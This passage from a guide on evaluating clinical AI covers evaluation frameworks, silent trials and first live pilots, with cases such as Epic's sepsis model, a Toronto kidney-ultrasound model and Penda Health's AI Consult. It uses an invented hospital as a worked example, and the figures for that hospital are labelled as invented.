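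One of You's co-authors, Rebecca Mishuris, is a vice president at Mass General Brigham, a large American health system that has used the approach for software that listens to consultations. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mass General Brigham takes ‘clinical trial’ approach to AI* reports that about 60% of clinicians said they were more likely to extend their careers because of the software, 80% said they spent more time looking at their patients, and about 20% reported fewer symptoms of burnout. These measures suit a tool meant to relieve clinicians, but they are self-reported and do not measure patients' health. The word "trial" in the title does not necessarily mean a randomised comparison.

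The analogy with drugs fails at several points besides the silent trial. Park and colleagues treat choosing an alert threshold as the counterpart of finding the right dose. A higher dose gives each patient more of the drug, whereas a lower threshold flags additional patients and does nothing extra for those the alert already flagged. The additional alerts also give nurses more work, which leaves them less time for everybody.

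Most clinical AI also works by informing someone's decision, so Park and colleagues conclude that a phase 3 trial should compare clinicians with and without the tool. Hospitals seldom have to choose between the software and a doctor, so a trial comparing those two would be less relevant to them.

Drug results also transfer between hospitals better than AI results do. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes software for diabetic eye disease that matched specialists in a large study of past photographs but failed in clinics in Thailand. It rejected images taken in poor lighting and timed out on slow internet. Hogg, Gunatilleke and Maniatopoulos (2025), in *Place-based evidence for clinical artificial intelligence implementation*, note that the value of the usual forms of evidence is in doubt when a tool's benefit depends so much on local conditions. Trials are still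 needed, but a hospital also needs some evidence of its own, even after a good phase 3 trial elsewhere.

Finally, the phases for drugs run mostly in one direction, but Park and colleagues concede that an AI system that keeps learning might need re-evaluation in several phases at once. They also want people other than the developers to do the evaluation, especially in the later phases. All six worked for IBM, which was developing health AI, so this advice was inconvenient for their employer. In drug development, regulators can check the company's work before approval. A hospital that adopts a drug-phase plan for AI uses the same terms but lacks that protection unless it arranges an independent check.

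### Choosing and combining frameworks

No framework covers the whole route from validation to routine use, so a hospital has to choose one to set the order of work and use others to fill the gaps. The choice depends mainly on who built the tool and whether it already affects care.

SALIENT is the best base for a model built in the hospital, because the team has to build and connect every component. Before tuning the model, the team should write the MRC programme theory and set its progression criteria, as Saini and colleagues recommend for IDEAL-AI. During the pilot, it can keep IDEAL's log of changes. It should freeze the system before the comparative trial. It should also revise the cost estimate after the silent trial and again after the pilot.

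**A bought product.** A hospital buying software should start at SALIENT's stage I, which includes a search for existing models. The company has usually tested the product on other hospitals' patients, but the buyer should still test it on its own records and then in a silent trial. Before signing, it needs to ask whether the software can run with its output hidden, and whether staff may see the scores and adjust the threshold. It should also ask what the price leaves out. According to one framework that Khan and colleagues reviewed, prices usually exclude hardware, installation, training and maintenance. For radiology products, Saini and colleagues point to ARCH-AI, a programme that covers local testing, workflow and quality checks in imaging departments.

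The MRC framework fits best when a hospital is already using a tool. The hospital can write the programme theory late, carry out an evaluability assessment and then choose a study. It can no longer run a clean silent trial on the same wards, because the alerts affect the outcomes. If a warning leads a doctor to give antibiotics early, the patient may never become ill enough to meet the definition of sepsis, and a useful alert will look like a false alarm in the records. Wards that haven't yet received the tool offer a better comparison. SALIENT's monitoring tasks can serve as a list of what the hospital should have been recording.

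**A surgical device that contains AI.** IDEAL should set the order, with a silent trial added before the first live use, as in IDEAL-AI. The surgeons' learning curves matter as well as the software's accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2026), which covers software that identifies structures around the gallbladder during keyhole surgery, proposes that the evidence should be stronger the closer the output comes to an irreversible action. By this rule, a program that labels a recording for teaching needs much less testing than one that shows a surgeon where to cut. The article also warns that better labelling is no substitute for evidence of fewer bile duct injuries, which are so rare that researchers would need many hospitals and long follow-up to detect a reduction.

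Risk should also determine how much of a framework a hospital applies to other tools. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) recommends evidence standards that rise with clinical risk. It also recommends comparing autonomous tools with the care that patients actually receive locally, which for some may be no treatment. That comparison is fair for an eye-screening program in a district with no specialist, but it makes the test easier to pass, so the hospital should still set a minimum level of accuracy. Mishuris also asks how rigorous testing should be for tools of different risk, but Becker's Hospital Review doesn't report an answer. A reasonable minimum for any tool that can affect care is a written intended use, a test on local patients, a named person who can stop it and a plan for monitoring.

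### Whether following a framework helps

Khan and colleagues sorted the 25 frameworks in their review by the steps of the plan-do-study-act cycle, which is common in quality improvement. Twenty-one frameworks (84%) covered planning, which includes the decision to buy. Thirteen (52%) covered the "do" step, putting the tool into clinical work, and 15 (60%) covered the "study" step, monitoring and evaluation. Six (24%) covered the "act" step, what to do with the results, and all six dealt only with improving the tool. Four frameworks covered all four steps, and seven covered just one.

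Costs also received little attention. Five frameworks considered the cost of buying and installing a tool, and one considered its cost once in use. Of 172 authors, 167 came from high-income countries, so the frameworks may rely on equipment and staff that many hospitals lack. The search ended in June 2022, so it missed SALIENT and IDEAL-AI.

Khan and colleagues describe many of the articles as expert opinion rather than empirical evidence. Similarly, in the SALIENT team's review of 20 frameworks, five had no stated method and two were based on their developers' own experience. Such frameworks may still contain good advice, but writing a framework down does not test it.

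There is more research on the use of frameworks, but it is seldom suited to showing whether they have an effect. *Application of frameworks for health technology implementation in primary and secondary care*, a 2026 review, found 95 studies from 2018 to 2025 that applied frameworks to health technology of all kinds. Of these, 56% were qualitative and 2% were trials. The review notes that success "remains inconsistent" even though frameworks exist. In emergency medicine, *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, also a 2026 review, found that five of 18 studies reported using a formal framework. Teams that involved frontline staff in design and deployment described smoother integration and more trust. This supports involving staff, which a team can do without a framework.

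Van der Vegt and colleagues call the reporting standards behind SALIENT effective, but the review they cite is about whether the CONSORT checklist improves trial reports. Better reports help readers judge a tool, but that doesn't mean patients benefit when a hospital follows a framework. No published study appears to have compared similar AI projects with and without a framework.

Such a comparison would be difficult. Hospitals that use frameworks probably have more money and more experienced staff, so their projects might go better anyway. The number of tools that reach routine use would also be a poor measure, because a good framework should stop some projects. If the invented hospital abandoned its alert after a silent trial showed that only 12% of the warnings were right, that would count as a failure by this measure. A better study would randomly assign projects to a framework, then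 record the number of problems found late, what each team had spent by then, and what happened to patients. Until someone does this, the case for using a framework rests on the specific mistakes it would help a team avoid, such as discovering during the pilot that the blood results arrive too late.

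## From past data to a silent trial on live patients

A hospital can learn a lot about an AI tool before any clinician acts on its output. The team first decides who will use the tool and what it should predict. It then tests the model on past records, builds the live data feed, runs the model silently and decides whether to start a pilot. Each step generally costs more than the one before it, so finding a fatal problem early saves money.

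### Defining the use and the outcome

The invented hospital's team wants its sepsis alert to prompt ward nurses to examine adult inpatients. It also has to decide which patients count as having sepsis, which can change the results even if the model stays the same. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested one model on 198,494 hospital visits under three established definitions. The positive predictive values below are for thresholds that balance sensitivity against specificity.

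| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Quality reporting by US hospitals | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The SEP-1 definition gave the best AUC, yet fewer than 7% of the alerts were correct, partly because so few patients meet that definition. A team that saw such results first could choose the definition that gave the number it preferred, so the hospital should write down its definition before testing.

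The choice of patients matters just as much. In 68% of visits, the patient went home from the emergency department. Many of these patients plainly did not have sepsis, so a model can easily rank them below the sick ones. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89. The lower figure is the better guide for an inpatient alert.

### Testing on past records

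The team trains the model on some past patients and tests it on others. Setting aside a random 20% of the records is the simplest way to do this, but also the most lenient test, because both groups share the same laboratory, scanners and record-keeping habits. Setting aside the most recent year is harder and fairer, since the live model will also be used on later patients. If a patient appears more than once, all their records have to go on the same side of the split. Otherwise the model may recognise the person instead of the disease.

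External validation comes next. A hospital that buys a product also needs local validation, a test on its own recent patients, because the company's results come from other hospitals.

TRIPOD+AI has replaced the 2015 TRIPOD checklist and is now the reporting guideline for all these studies. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items with 52 parts and marks whether each part applies to developing a model, evaluating one or both. Reporting several of these items would have exposed the problems described later in this section.

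| What authors must report | What this means for the sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose, users and place in the care pathway | Who receives the alert, and what they should do |
| The outcome, and how and when they assessed it | Which definition of sepsis, and within how many hours of the score |
| How and when staff measured each input | Whether a blood result carries the time of sampling or of release |
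| The reason for the sample size | Enough patients with sepsis, as well as enough admissions |
| Differences between the development and evaluation data | New wards, new laboratory equipment, older patients |
| Performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups | Sensitivity in, for example, men and women separately |
| How to handle poor or missing inputs in use (development studies only) | What the score does when the data feed drops out |

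Collins and colleagues refer readers to a separate tool, PROBAST, for judging a study's quality. They avoid the word "validation", partly because machine learning researchers often use "validation data" for the records they use to tune a model. Collins and colleagues also reject the idea that a model can ever be permanently validated. A buyer who reads that a product is "validated" should therefore ask on which patients, and when.

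Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI as an intervention* that the checklist requires authors to discuss how clinicians will use the model, but not to explain how that use justifies the way the model was built and tested. A team could describe a ward alert accurately, report an AUC that includes thousands of people who went home, and still comply.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018 that used the same coefficients everywhere, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to Dutta and colleagues, an external validation published by Andrew Wong and others in 2021 found an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold tested, the model caught 33% of patients with sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were correct. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that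 the AUC in external validations of this first version has ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different method, an ensemble of decision trees, and each hospital retrains it on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, about twice the old version's share.

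On a scale from 0 to 100, the score threshold that gave 60% sensitivity was 14 at one health system and 37 at another. A threshold chosen at one hospital could therefore perform badly at another, even with the same product. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

These figures come from hospitals where the new version was already sending alerts. An alert can lead a doctor to order blood cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so the alert may help create the cases it appears to predict. Wong and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the switch, which is reassuring. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

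Mass General Brigham ran the second version silently before deciding whether to use it, in the study where Dutta and colleagues compared definitions of sepsis. The model had been trained on about 250,000 local visits from early 2023. From 17 March to 31 August 2024, it scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, and clinicians could not see the scores. At the balanced threshold for Sepsis-3, the model detected 82% of cases, typically 3.4 hours before the patient met the definition. But more than a fifth of all visits reached that threshold, and no threshold produced alerts that were correct more than half the time.

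Readers comparing such studies also have to check what the researchers counted. The figures so far are based on one prediction per visit. When Wong and colleagues also counted every 15-minute score separately and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours, only 2% to 4% of the high scores were right. The per-visit figure is useful for making a list of patients to watch, but the per-score figure is closer to what a nurse would face if every high score set off a pager.

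### Why good results on past data fail on live patients

Patients differ between places and over time. The new Epic model performed worst at the two health systems whose data came only from specialist referral centres. More of the patients there developed sepsis after admission, when they were already seriously ill with something else, which makes sepsis harder to predict. A model trained mainly on emergency patients would have the same problem on the wards.

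Some inputs arrive too late for the model to use. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the new model's scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis definition within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. At the University of Michigan, where the share was 30%, a sensitivity of 60% among the remaining patients means the model detected about 42% of all patients with sepsis. A team can discover much of this without a live feed by replaying old admissions and giving the model each result only from the time the laboratory released it.

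Researchers usually assign the labels, which record who had the disease and when, after the event. If a sepsis model's inputs include actions doctors take because they already suspect sepsis, the model can score well by following the doctors. The first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotics as an input. When another team counted only the predictions made before treatment, the model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

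Dutta and colleagues conclude that the second version does not have this weakness. Its AUC held up for scores from before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures. But for scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors also order when they suspect sepsis, the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A different measure, based on the share of correct alerts, improved at the same time, so the evidence is mixed.

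Labels can also be missing. Joshi and colleagues describe models for detecting structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram, a cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity. The only patients with a confirmed diagnosis are those who also had an echocardiogram, an expensive ultrasound scan. A model that performs well among them may do much worse among everyone with an electrocardiogram, because the disease is rarer in that larger group.

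The live system may also store images in a different file type or report a blood test in different units, and the software may accept the altered input without an error message.

### The hydronephrosis silent trial

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which several of these things changed at once. The model, developed at a children's hospital in Toronto, uses ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. It estimates which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. Most cases resolve by themselves, so a reliable prediction could spare some children painful tests.

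The team had 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children, many scanned repeatedly. On a random 20% of these scans, the AUC was 0.90. From August to December 2020, researchers ran the model on new scans while the clinical team, who could not see the results, treated the children as usual. On these 523 kidneys the AUC was 0.50, the same as guessing. The model flagged every kidney as obstructed, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was zero.

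The researchers found three differences. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61. A larger share of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side (42% instead of 36%). The images looked different even after identical cropping and adjustment, because the original files were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. The team tried to correct for these differences in turn.

| Version of the model | Test scans | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
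|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Random 20% of original scans | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| With the child's age and the side of the kidney added | First silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Same, with the new images saved as JPEGs | First silent trial | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Same, retrained with the first silent trial's scans | Second silent trial | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

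Nearly all the improvement came from the file format. A version that used only the images, without age or side, reached 0.84 and 0.92 in the last two tests. Joshi and colleagues argue that comparing the two groups of patients beforehand could have saved time. That is sensible in general, but here comparing only the children would have pointed to the wrong cause. Running the model on one day's live files would have been more useful, because it would have shown that the model flagged every kidney.

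The 0.91 is more trustworthy than the 0.85 because it came from the second silent trial, which used 711 other kidneys, whereas the team had found the remedy on the scans that produced the 0.85. Even in the second trial, only about one flag in five was correct, because only 75 of the kidneys were obstructed and the model wrongly flagged nearly 300 unobstructed ones.

Kwong and colleagues also checked whether the model worked equally well for different groups. Sensitivity was above 90% in every group where they could measure it, which they took as support for the model's safety. But some groups were tiny, and the 100% sensitivity for girls rests on only six obstructed kidneys. Detecting all six is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%. The trial also took place at a single hospital and counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery, a decision that partly reflects the surgeon's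 judgement and the family's wishes.

Researchers can also use silent trials to answer practical questions. The Toronto team found that a new user could get a result in under a minute. The team also asked 44 families about AI in their child's care. Two-thirds supported it, and some of the others feared it would replace contact with the doctor.

### Running a silent trial

The model must not change during the trial. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe software that runs silent trials for AI that analyses pathology slides. They installed it at three institutions to test a model that predicts from an ordinary stained slide whether a tumour carries a particular mutation. The software finds eligible slides, submits each slide once, and records the model version, the result, the time taken and any failure.

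Teams can easily neglect the record of failures. Suppose the sepsis model never scores 8% of patients because their identity numbers don't match. If the team keeps only the scores, it will calculate sensitivity on the other 92% and won't learn that the model can't flag the missing 8%. The team should count eligible patients from a separate source, such as the admissions list.

A silent trial also needs a way to establish which patients had the disease. Wong and colleagues point out that their definition of sepsis required cultures and antibiotics, so it left out patients whom nobody treated. If a silent alert correctly flagged such a patient, the study would count it as a false alarm, even though the alert could have helped that patient most. Doctors can estimate how often this happens by reviewing a random sample of flagged and unflagged records after the patients have gone home.

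With slow diseases, the outcome may come long after the trial. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, ran chest X-ray software silently for two months at seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester. They could not wait to see which of the 13,802 patients turned out to have cancer, so they measured sensitivity on 1,282 past patients with confirmed lung cancer and used the silent run to count how many X-rays the software would move up the queue.

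The software can report 124 different findings, and the hospitals had to choose which should make an X-ray urgent. A list of 18 findings caught 91% of the past cancers and prioritised 11% of the X-rays from the silent run. A list of 41 caught 97% but prioritised 38%. The clinicians chose a list of 32, which caught 96% and prioritised 22%. The sensitivity figures are probably too high, because the team left out cancers for which the original radiologist had reported nothing abnormal.

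### How long to run

The length of the silent trial depends first on the number of patients with the disease. The earlier calculation found that about 250 patients with sepsis would be enough to measure sensitivity to within five percentage points, assuming a sensitivity of 80%. If the true figure is 60%, the same precision takes about 370 patients, or four and a half months of admissions at the invented hospital. Measuring sensitivity in subgroups takes longer. If a tenth of the cases are on surgical wards, three months would provide 25 of them, and the margin of error would be about plus or minus 16 points.

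A silent trial can also miss seasonal effects. The silent run at Mass General Brigham covered nearly 200,000 visits but no winter, when hospitals see many feverish influenza patients who may set off false alerts. A hospital that cannot wait a year can at least test the model on the previous winter's records.

A silent trial of any length cannot show how nurses will react to the alerts or, as Dutta and colleagues caution, whether patients will benefit. It also cannot guarantee that the model will work as well next year or at another hospital.

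### Varied practice and missing guidance

In 2026, *Nature Health* published a scoping review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that mapped the research on silent trials. The review identified 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries, according to Campanella and colleagues. The trade magazine mivision, covering the review, reported that there were no formal guidelines for conducting these trials.

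The term "silent trial" has no settled meaning, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* calls the evidence from this phase "conceptually unsettled". At Singapore General Hospital, five nurses and five junior doctors took part in a "silent deployment" of a chatbot that answers questions about preparing patients for surgery. According to *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), they could question it only after finalising their own decisions. This is a reasonable way to test a tool that produces text, but the treating clinicians saw the output. A worrying answer might well have led a doctor to reopen a decision, a risk that a fully hidden trial avoids.

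An international group called Project CANAIRI is preparing guidance. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) introduced the project and argued for evaluating AI locally. Melissa McCradden, who leads the project and is a co-author of the review, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* that she hopes silent trials will become mandatory. The hydronephrosis study, on which she also worked, is a good argument for silent trials. A strict requirement would be hardest to meet for hospitals that have no live data feed for research, as was the case in much of Australia in 2024, unless somebody paid for one.

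### Deciding on the sepsis alert

Without formal guidance, the invented hospital has to write its own progression criteria, which it does before the silent trial starts, using the traffic-light system from the MRC framework. It sets the green level for sensitivity at 70%, the minimum it has already chosen for the pilot. At 20 minutes per alert, the limit of seven alerts for each correctly flagged patient means up to two hours and 20 minutes of a nurse's time.

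The trial runs for three months and covers 5,000 admissions, 250 of them with sepsis. All the results are invented.

| Criterion | Green | Amber | Red | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70% or more | 50% to 69% | Under 50% | 60% (150 of 250): amber |
| Alerts per patient correctly flagged | Up to 5 | More than 5, up to 7 | More than 7 | 5.8 (863 alerts): amber |
| Correct alerts that came before treatment | 50% or more | 30% to 49% | Under 30% | 50% (75 of 150): green |
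| Admissions that the model scored on schedule | 95% or more | 90% to 94% | Under 90% | 97%: green |

Specificity stayed at 85%, but sensitivity was 20 points lower than on past data. Over a year, the alert would catch 600 of the 1,000 patients with sepsis instead of 800, and would still raise 2,850 false alarms. The positive predictive value would fall from about 22% to 17%. Nurses would answer almost as many alerts (3,450 instead of 3,650), but the alert would catch a quarter fewer patients with sepsis. Under the earlier assumptions about response and treatment, the alert would prevent 3.6 deaths a year instead of 4.8, and the cost per death prevented would rise from about £28,000 to £37,000.

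With 250 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from 54% to 66%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the amber result. The team could lower the threshold to catch more patients, but this would also cause more false alarms, which might push the second criterion into red.

It looks instead at the 100 patients whom the alert missed. For about half of them, the decisive blood result had taken up to four hours to reach the live record, a delay that the past data did not show. The fourth criterion was green because the model had scored these patients on schedule, though with old results. The engineers connect the feed directly to the laboratory system.

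The hospital had agreed that any amber result would mean a repair and another silent trial on new patients. This rule adds three months, and the clinicians who want the alert will probably object. But, as with the Toronto model, the hospital can only find out whether the repair works by testing it on new patients. Suppose that in the second trial the alert catches 200 of 250 patients (80%), with 4.6 alerts for each patient caught, and the other two criteria stay green. The hospital can then start a pilot.

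## First live use with clinicians

The repaired sepsis alert has passed its second silent trial, so the invented hospital can start its pilot. Nurses will see the alerts during the pilot, so the hospital will be testing the nurses and the software together rather than the software alone. Good software doesn't guarantee that the combination will work well.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Physicians who could consult a large language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only the usual reference sources, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. A hospital that had tested only the model would have expected a much larger improvement than physicians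 achieved with it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites later work suggesting that physicians benefit more if they first learn how to use such tools.

### Over-reliance and ignored alerts

Clinicians can trust a tool too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The researchers simulated the AI and decided how often it would be wrong, so these results don't show how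 often radiologists are misled in practice.

*From model failure to system harm* summarises a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing clinicians an image-based explanation did not significantly protect them, so explanations may not help much. A hospital therefore can't assume that a tool is safe just because a doctor sees every output.

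Staff can also ignore a tool. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023. If nurses in the hypothetical hospital responded promptly to 13% of alerts instead of 60%, the alert would lead to earlier treatment for 52 patients a year instead of 240 and prevent about one death instead of five.

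A pilot has to look for both problems. The overall share of alerts that staff accept is a poor guide, because a high share could mean either that the alerts are good or that nobody is checking them.

### What DECIDE-AI covers

DECIDE-AI is the reporting guideline for this stage. Vasey and colleagues developed it with 151 experts from 18 countries, including clinicians, engineers, regulators and patient representatives. Of these experts, 123 rated possible checklist items in a first online round and 138 in a second. A group of 16 then voted on each item, and an item needed 80% of the votes to be included. Despite efforts to recruit widely, the experts came disproportionately from Europe, especially the United Kingdom.

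The DECIDE-AI checklist has 17 items specific to AI and ten generic ones, such as the study's objectives and the authors' conflicts of interest. It is meant to improve reporting on whether the tool is useful at small scale, whether it is safe, how people work with it, and what a larger trial would need. How people work with a tool is the subject of human factors, a discipline long used in aviation and the military that studies how the design of equipment and tasks affects the people who use them.

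Some of the items matter more than others to a hospital deciding whether to go on.

| Subject | What authors must report | Question for the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Users | How they chose the users, how many, and what training they gave | Did only keen nurses take part? |
| Errors and harms | Faults in the software, equipment or use, with their frequency, causes and effects on patients | Did anyone wait longer for treatment because no alert had fired? |
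| Use and agreement | How often staff used the tool as intended, and when and why they departed from its advice | Why did nurses dismiss alerts that were right? |
| Human factors | Tests of usability by a recognised method, and users' learning curves | Can a nurse find the reason for an alert during a drug round? |
| Changes | What changed during the study, when, why and with what effect | Which version produced the results? |

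After long discussion, the experts agreed that the tool's users count as study participants, because researchers collect data about them and their experience can affect how well the tool works. A pilot with ten enthusiastic volunteers as users could overstate the benefit as much as one with ten unusually healthy patients.

Vasey and colleagues made a comparison group optional, since a pilot is usually too small to show a difference in outcomes. They left out users' trust in the tool because researchers have no accepted way to measure it. A hospital can gauge trust indirectly by counting how often staff follow the tool's advice when it turns out to be wrong.

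Published studies often omit much of this. The review *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* covered six clinical evaluations, which reported a median of 3.5 of the 17 AI-specific items. None reported whether errors had occurred, so readers can't conclude that there were none.

### Sites, users and supervision

The hypothetical hospital chooses one medical and one surgical ward, which together take a fifth of its adult admissions and would get about two alerts a day. Every nurse on the two wards takes part, including night staff. In a short training session, they learn that nearly four in five alerts are false and that a patient without an alert may still have sepsis.

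Training was more demanding in a pilot in Bungoma County, rural Kenya. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) describes the ten-month pilot of AIFYA, a tablet program that uses a language model to recommend care for newborns. Staff had to attend a two-day course and score at least 80% in a test before they could use the program, and fifty qualified. Experienced users at each hospital then coached new colleagues, which kept the pilot going as staff left.

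Supervision can be much closer than this. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE, a Google chatbot that interviews patients before an urgent appointment and suggests possible diagnoses. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients of a Boston clinic completed a conversation with it. A doctor watched each one live over a video link and had to intervene under any of four conditions:

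- immediate concern that someone would come to harm;
- serious distress caused by the chatbot;
- potential for clinical harm;
- a request from the patient to stop.

After the first ten patients, the researchers paused recruitment, as planned, and reviewed all the data. The doctors never had to stop a conversation, though on three occasions they spoke to the patient to clarify or correct something. In one case, AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming.

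The result applies to AMIE with a doctor watching, and to patients who could use a computer at home, because the study excluded people who had only a phone. AMIE was separate from the clinic's record system, so staff had to email each transcript to the doctor who would see the patient. Doctors returned a survey for 60 visits, and in 16 of those the doctor had not had a chance to read the transcript.

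With two alerts a day, the invented hospital doesn't need live supervision. A senior doctor reviews every alert within a day, and the team pauses after the first 40 to look at all the records. It also names a person on each shift who can switch the alert off, and agrees on what would trigger this:

- a serious harm that the reviewing doctor thinks the alert probably helped to cause;
- a failure of the data feed that staff did not know about;
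- prompt responses to fewer than 40% of any 50 consecutive alerts;
- a fall in sensitivity below 70%.

If the alert goes off, nurses return to screening by hand, so they need to keep that skill during the pilot.

### A workflow failure in Nairobi

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a far larger pilot, run in 2025 by Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to check the record while the clinician is still writing it. A green response means no concern, and a yellow one offers advice that the clinician may open. A red response appears as a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half the clinicians at 15 clinics. For the others it ran silently, so that the researchers could see which warnings those clinicians would have received.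 The study covered nearly 40,000 visits.

Penda had tested the tool extensively beforehand and treated the first month of use as a settling-in period. Staff visited every clinic to watch clinicians at work and found a problem that testing had missed. When many clinicians used the tool at once, it responded so slowly that its advice often came too late. Engineers rewrote the code and brought the average response time below three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had left to collect medicines, so even a fast response could not change the prescription. Penda coached them to write their notes during the consultation.

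Red warnings were also not reliably visible at first. During that month, an infant with vomiting, fever and a low oxygen level died. The tool had produced several red warnings recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen them, because Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged warnings.

A silent trial could not have revealed this fault. The invented hospital should therefore test the display with every ward computer running. From the first day, it should also record when each alert appears on a screen and who opens it.

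Penda tracked whether clinicians acted on warnings by measuring the share of visits in which the tool's last response was still red. At the start this was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the tool was making little difference. After the repairs, Penda appointed clinicians as champions at each clinic, offered individual coaching and sent clinicians their own figures. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Clinicians with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors than the others in the first month, a difference that could be due to chance, and 13% fewer in the following seven weeks. The repairs and the coaching overlapped, so their effects cannot be separated. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

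Clinicians who could see the tool's responses also seemed to learn to avoid common mistakes before any warning appeared. The share of their visits in which the first response was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. But visits took longer when clinicians could see the responses, with a median of 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0, and a busy clinic would have to make room for the extra time.

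### Logging advice and changing the tool

In the AIFYA pilot, reported by Kuria and colleagues, clinicians had to acknowledge, modify or reject every recommendation, and the program logged the choice. Two newborn specialists independently assessed 118 recommendations, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged 75% correct, 15% partly correct and 10% incorrect, meaning potentially unsafe or contrary to guidelines. The review did not examine whether staff had accepted the 12 incorrect recommendations, so it does not show how often clinicians caught the program's errors, which a hospital also needs to know.

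The invented hospital combines the two. For each alert, it records the score, the time, the software version, what the nurse did and why, and later whether the patient had sepsis. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a ready-made system of this kind for scans, in use at six hospitals, which links each piece of clinician feedback to the model version that produced the result.

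Hospitals cannot tell from a log alone why something went wrong. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes that they review AI failures and near misses one case at a time, as surgeons do in their regular meetings on deaths and complications. Reviewers would follow each case from the input data through the output and the user's interpretation to the action on the ward. In the case of the infant in Nairobi, they would have examined the screen as well as the model.

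Clinical teams often want to change a tool during its pilot. One hospital system ran weekly improvement cycles while piloting its sepsis tools, according to *Alert to Action*. The experts behind DECIDE-AI had mixed opinions on such changes, but Vasey and colleagues accept them in a pilot if the team makes them safely and reports them, since a pilot seldom aims to settle whether a tool is effective. After 50 of the 100 AMIE conversations, the researchers switched to a faster model because replies had become slow. They expected only a small loss of quality, but the conversations come from two different systems.

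The invented hospital sets limits in advance on changes during the pilot. The ward team may reword the alert. Changing the threshold or recipient requires a test on past records, then approval from the doctor in charge of safety. If the model is retrained, the pilot ends and the alert returns to a silent trial. The team records each change in the log it borrowed from IDEAL.

### Research or service improvement

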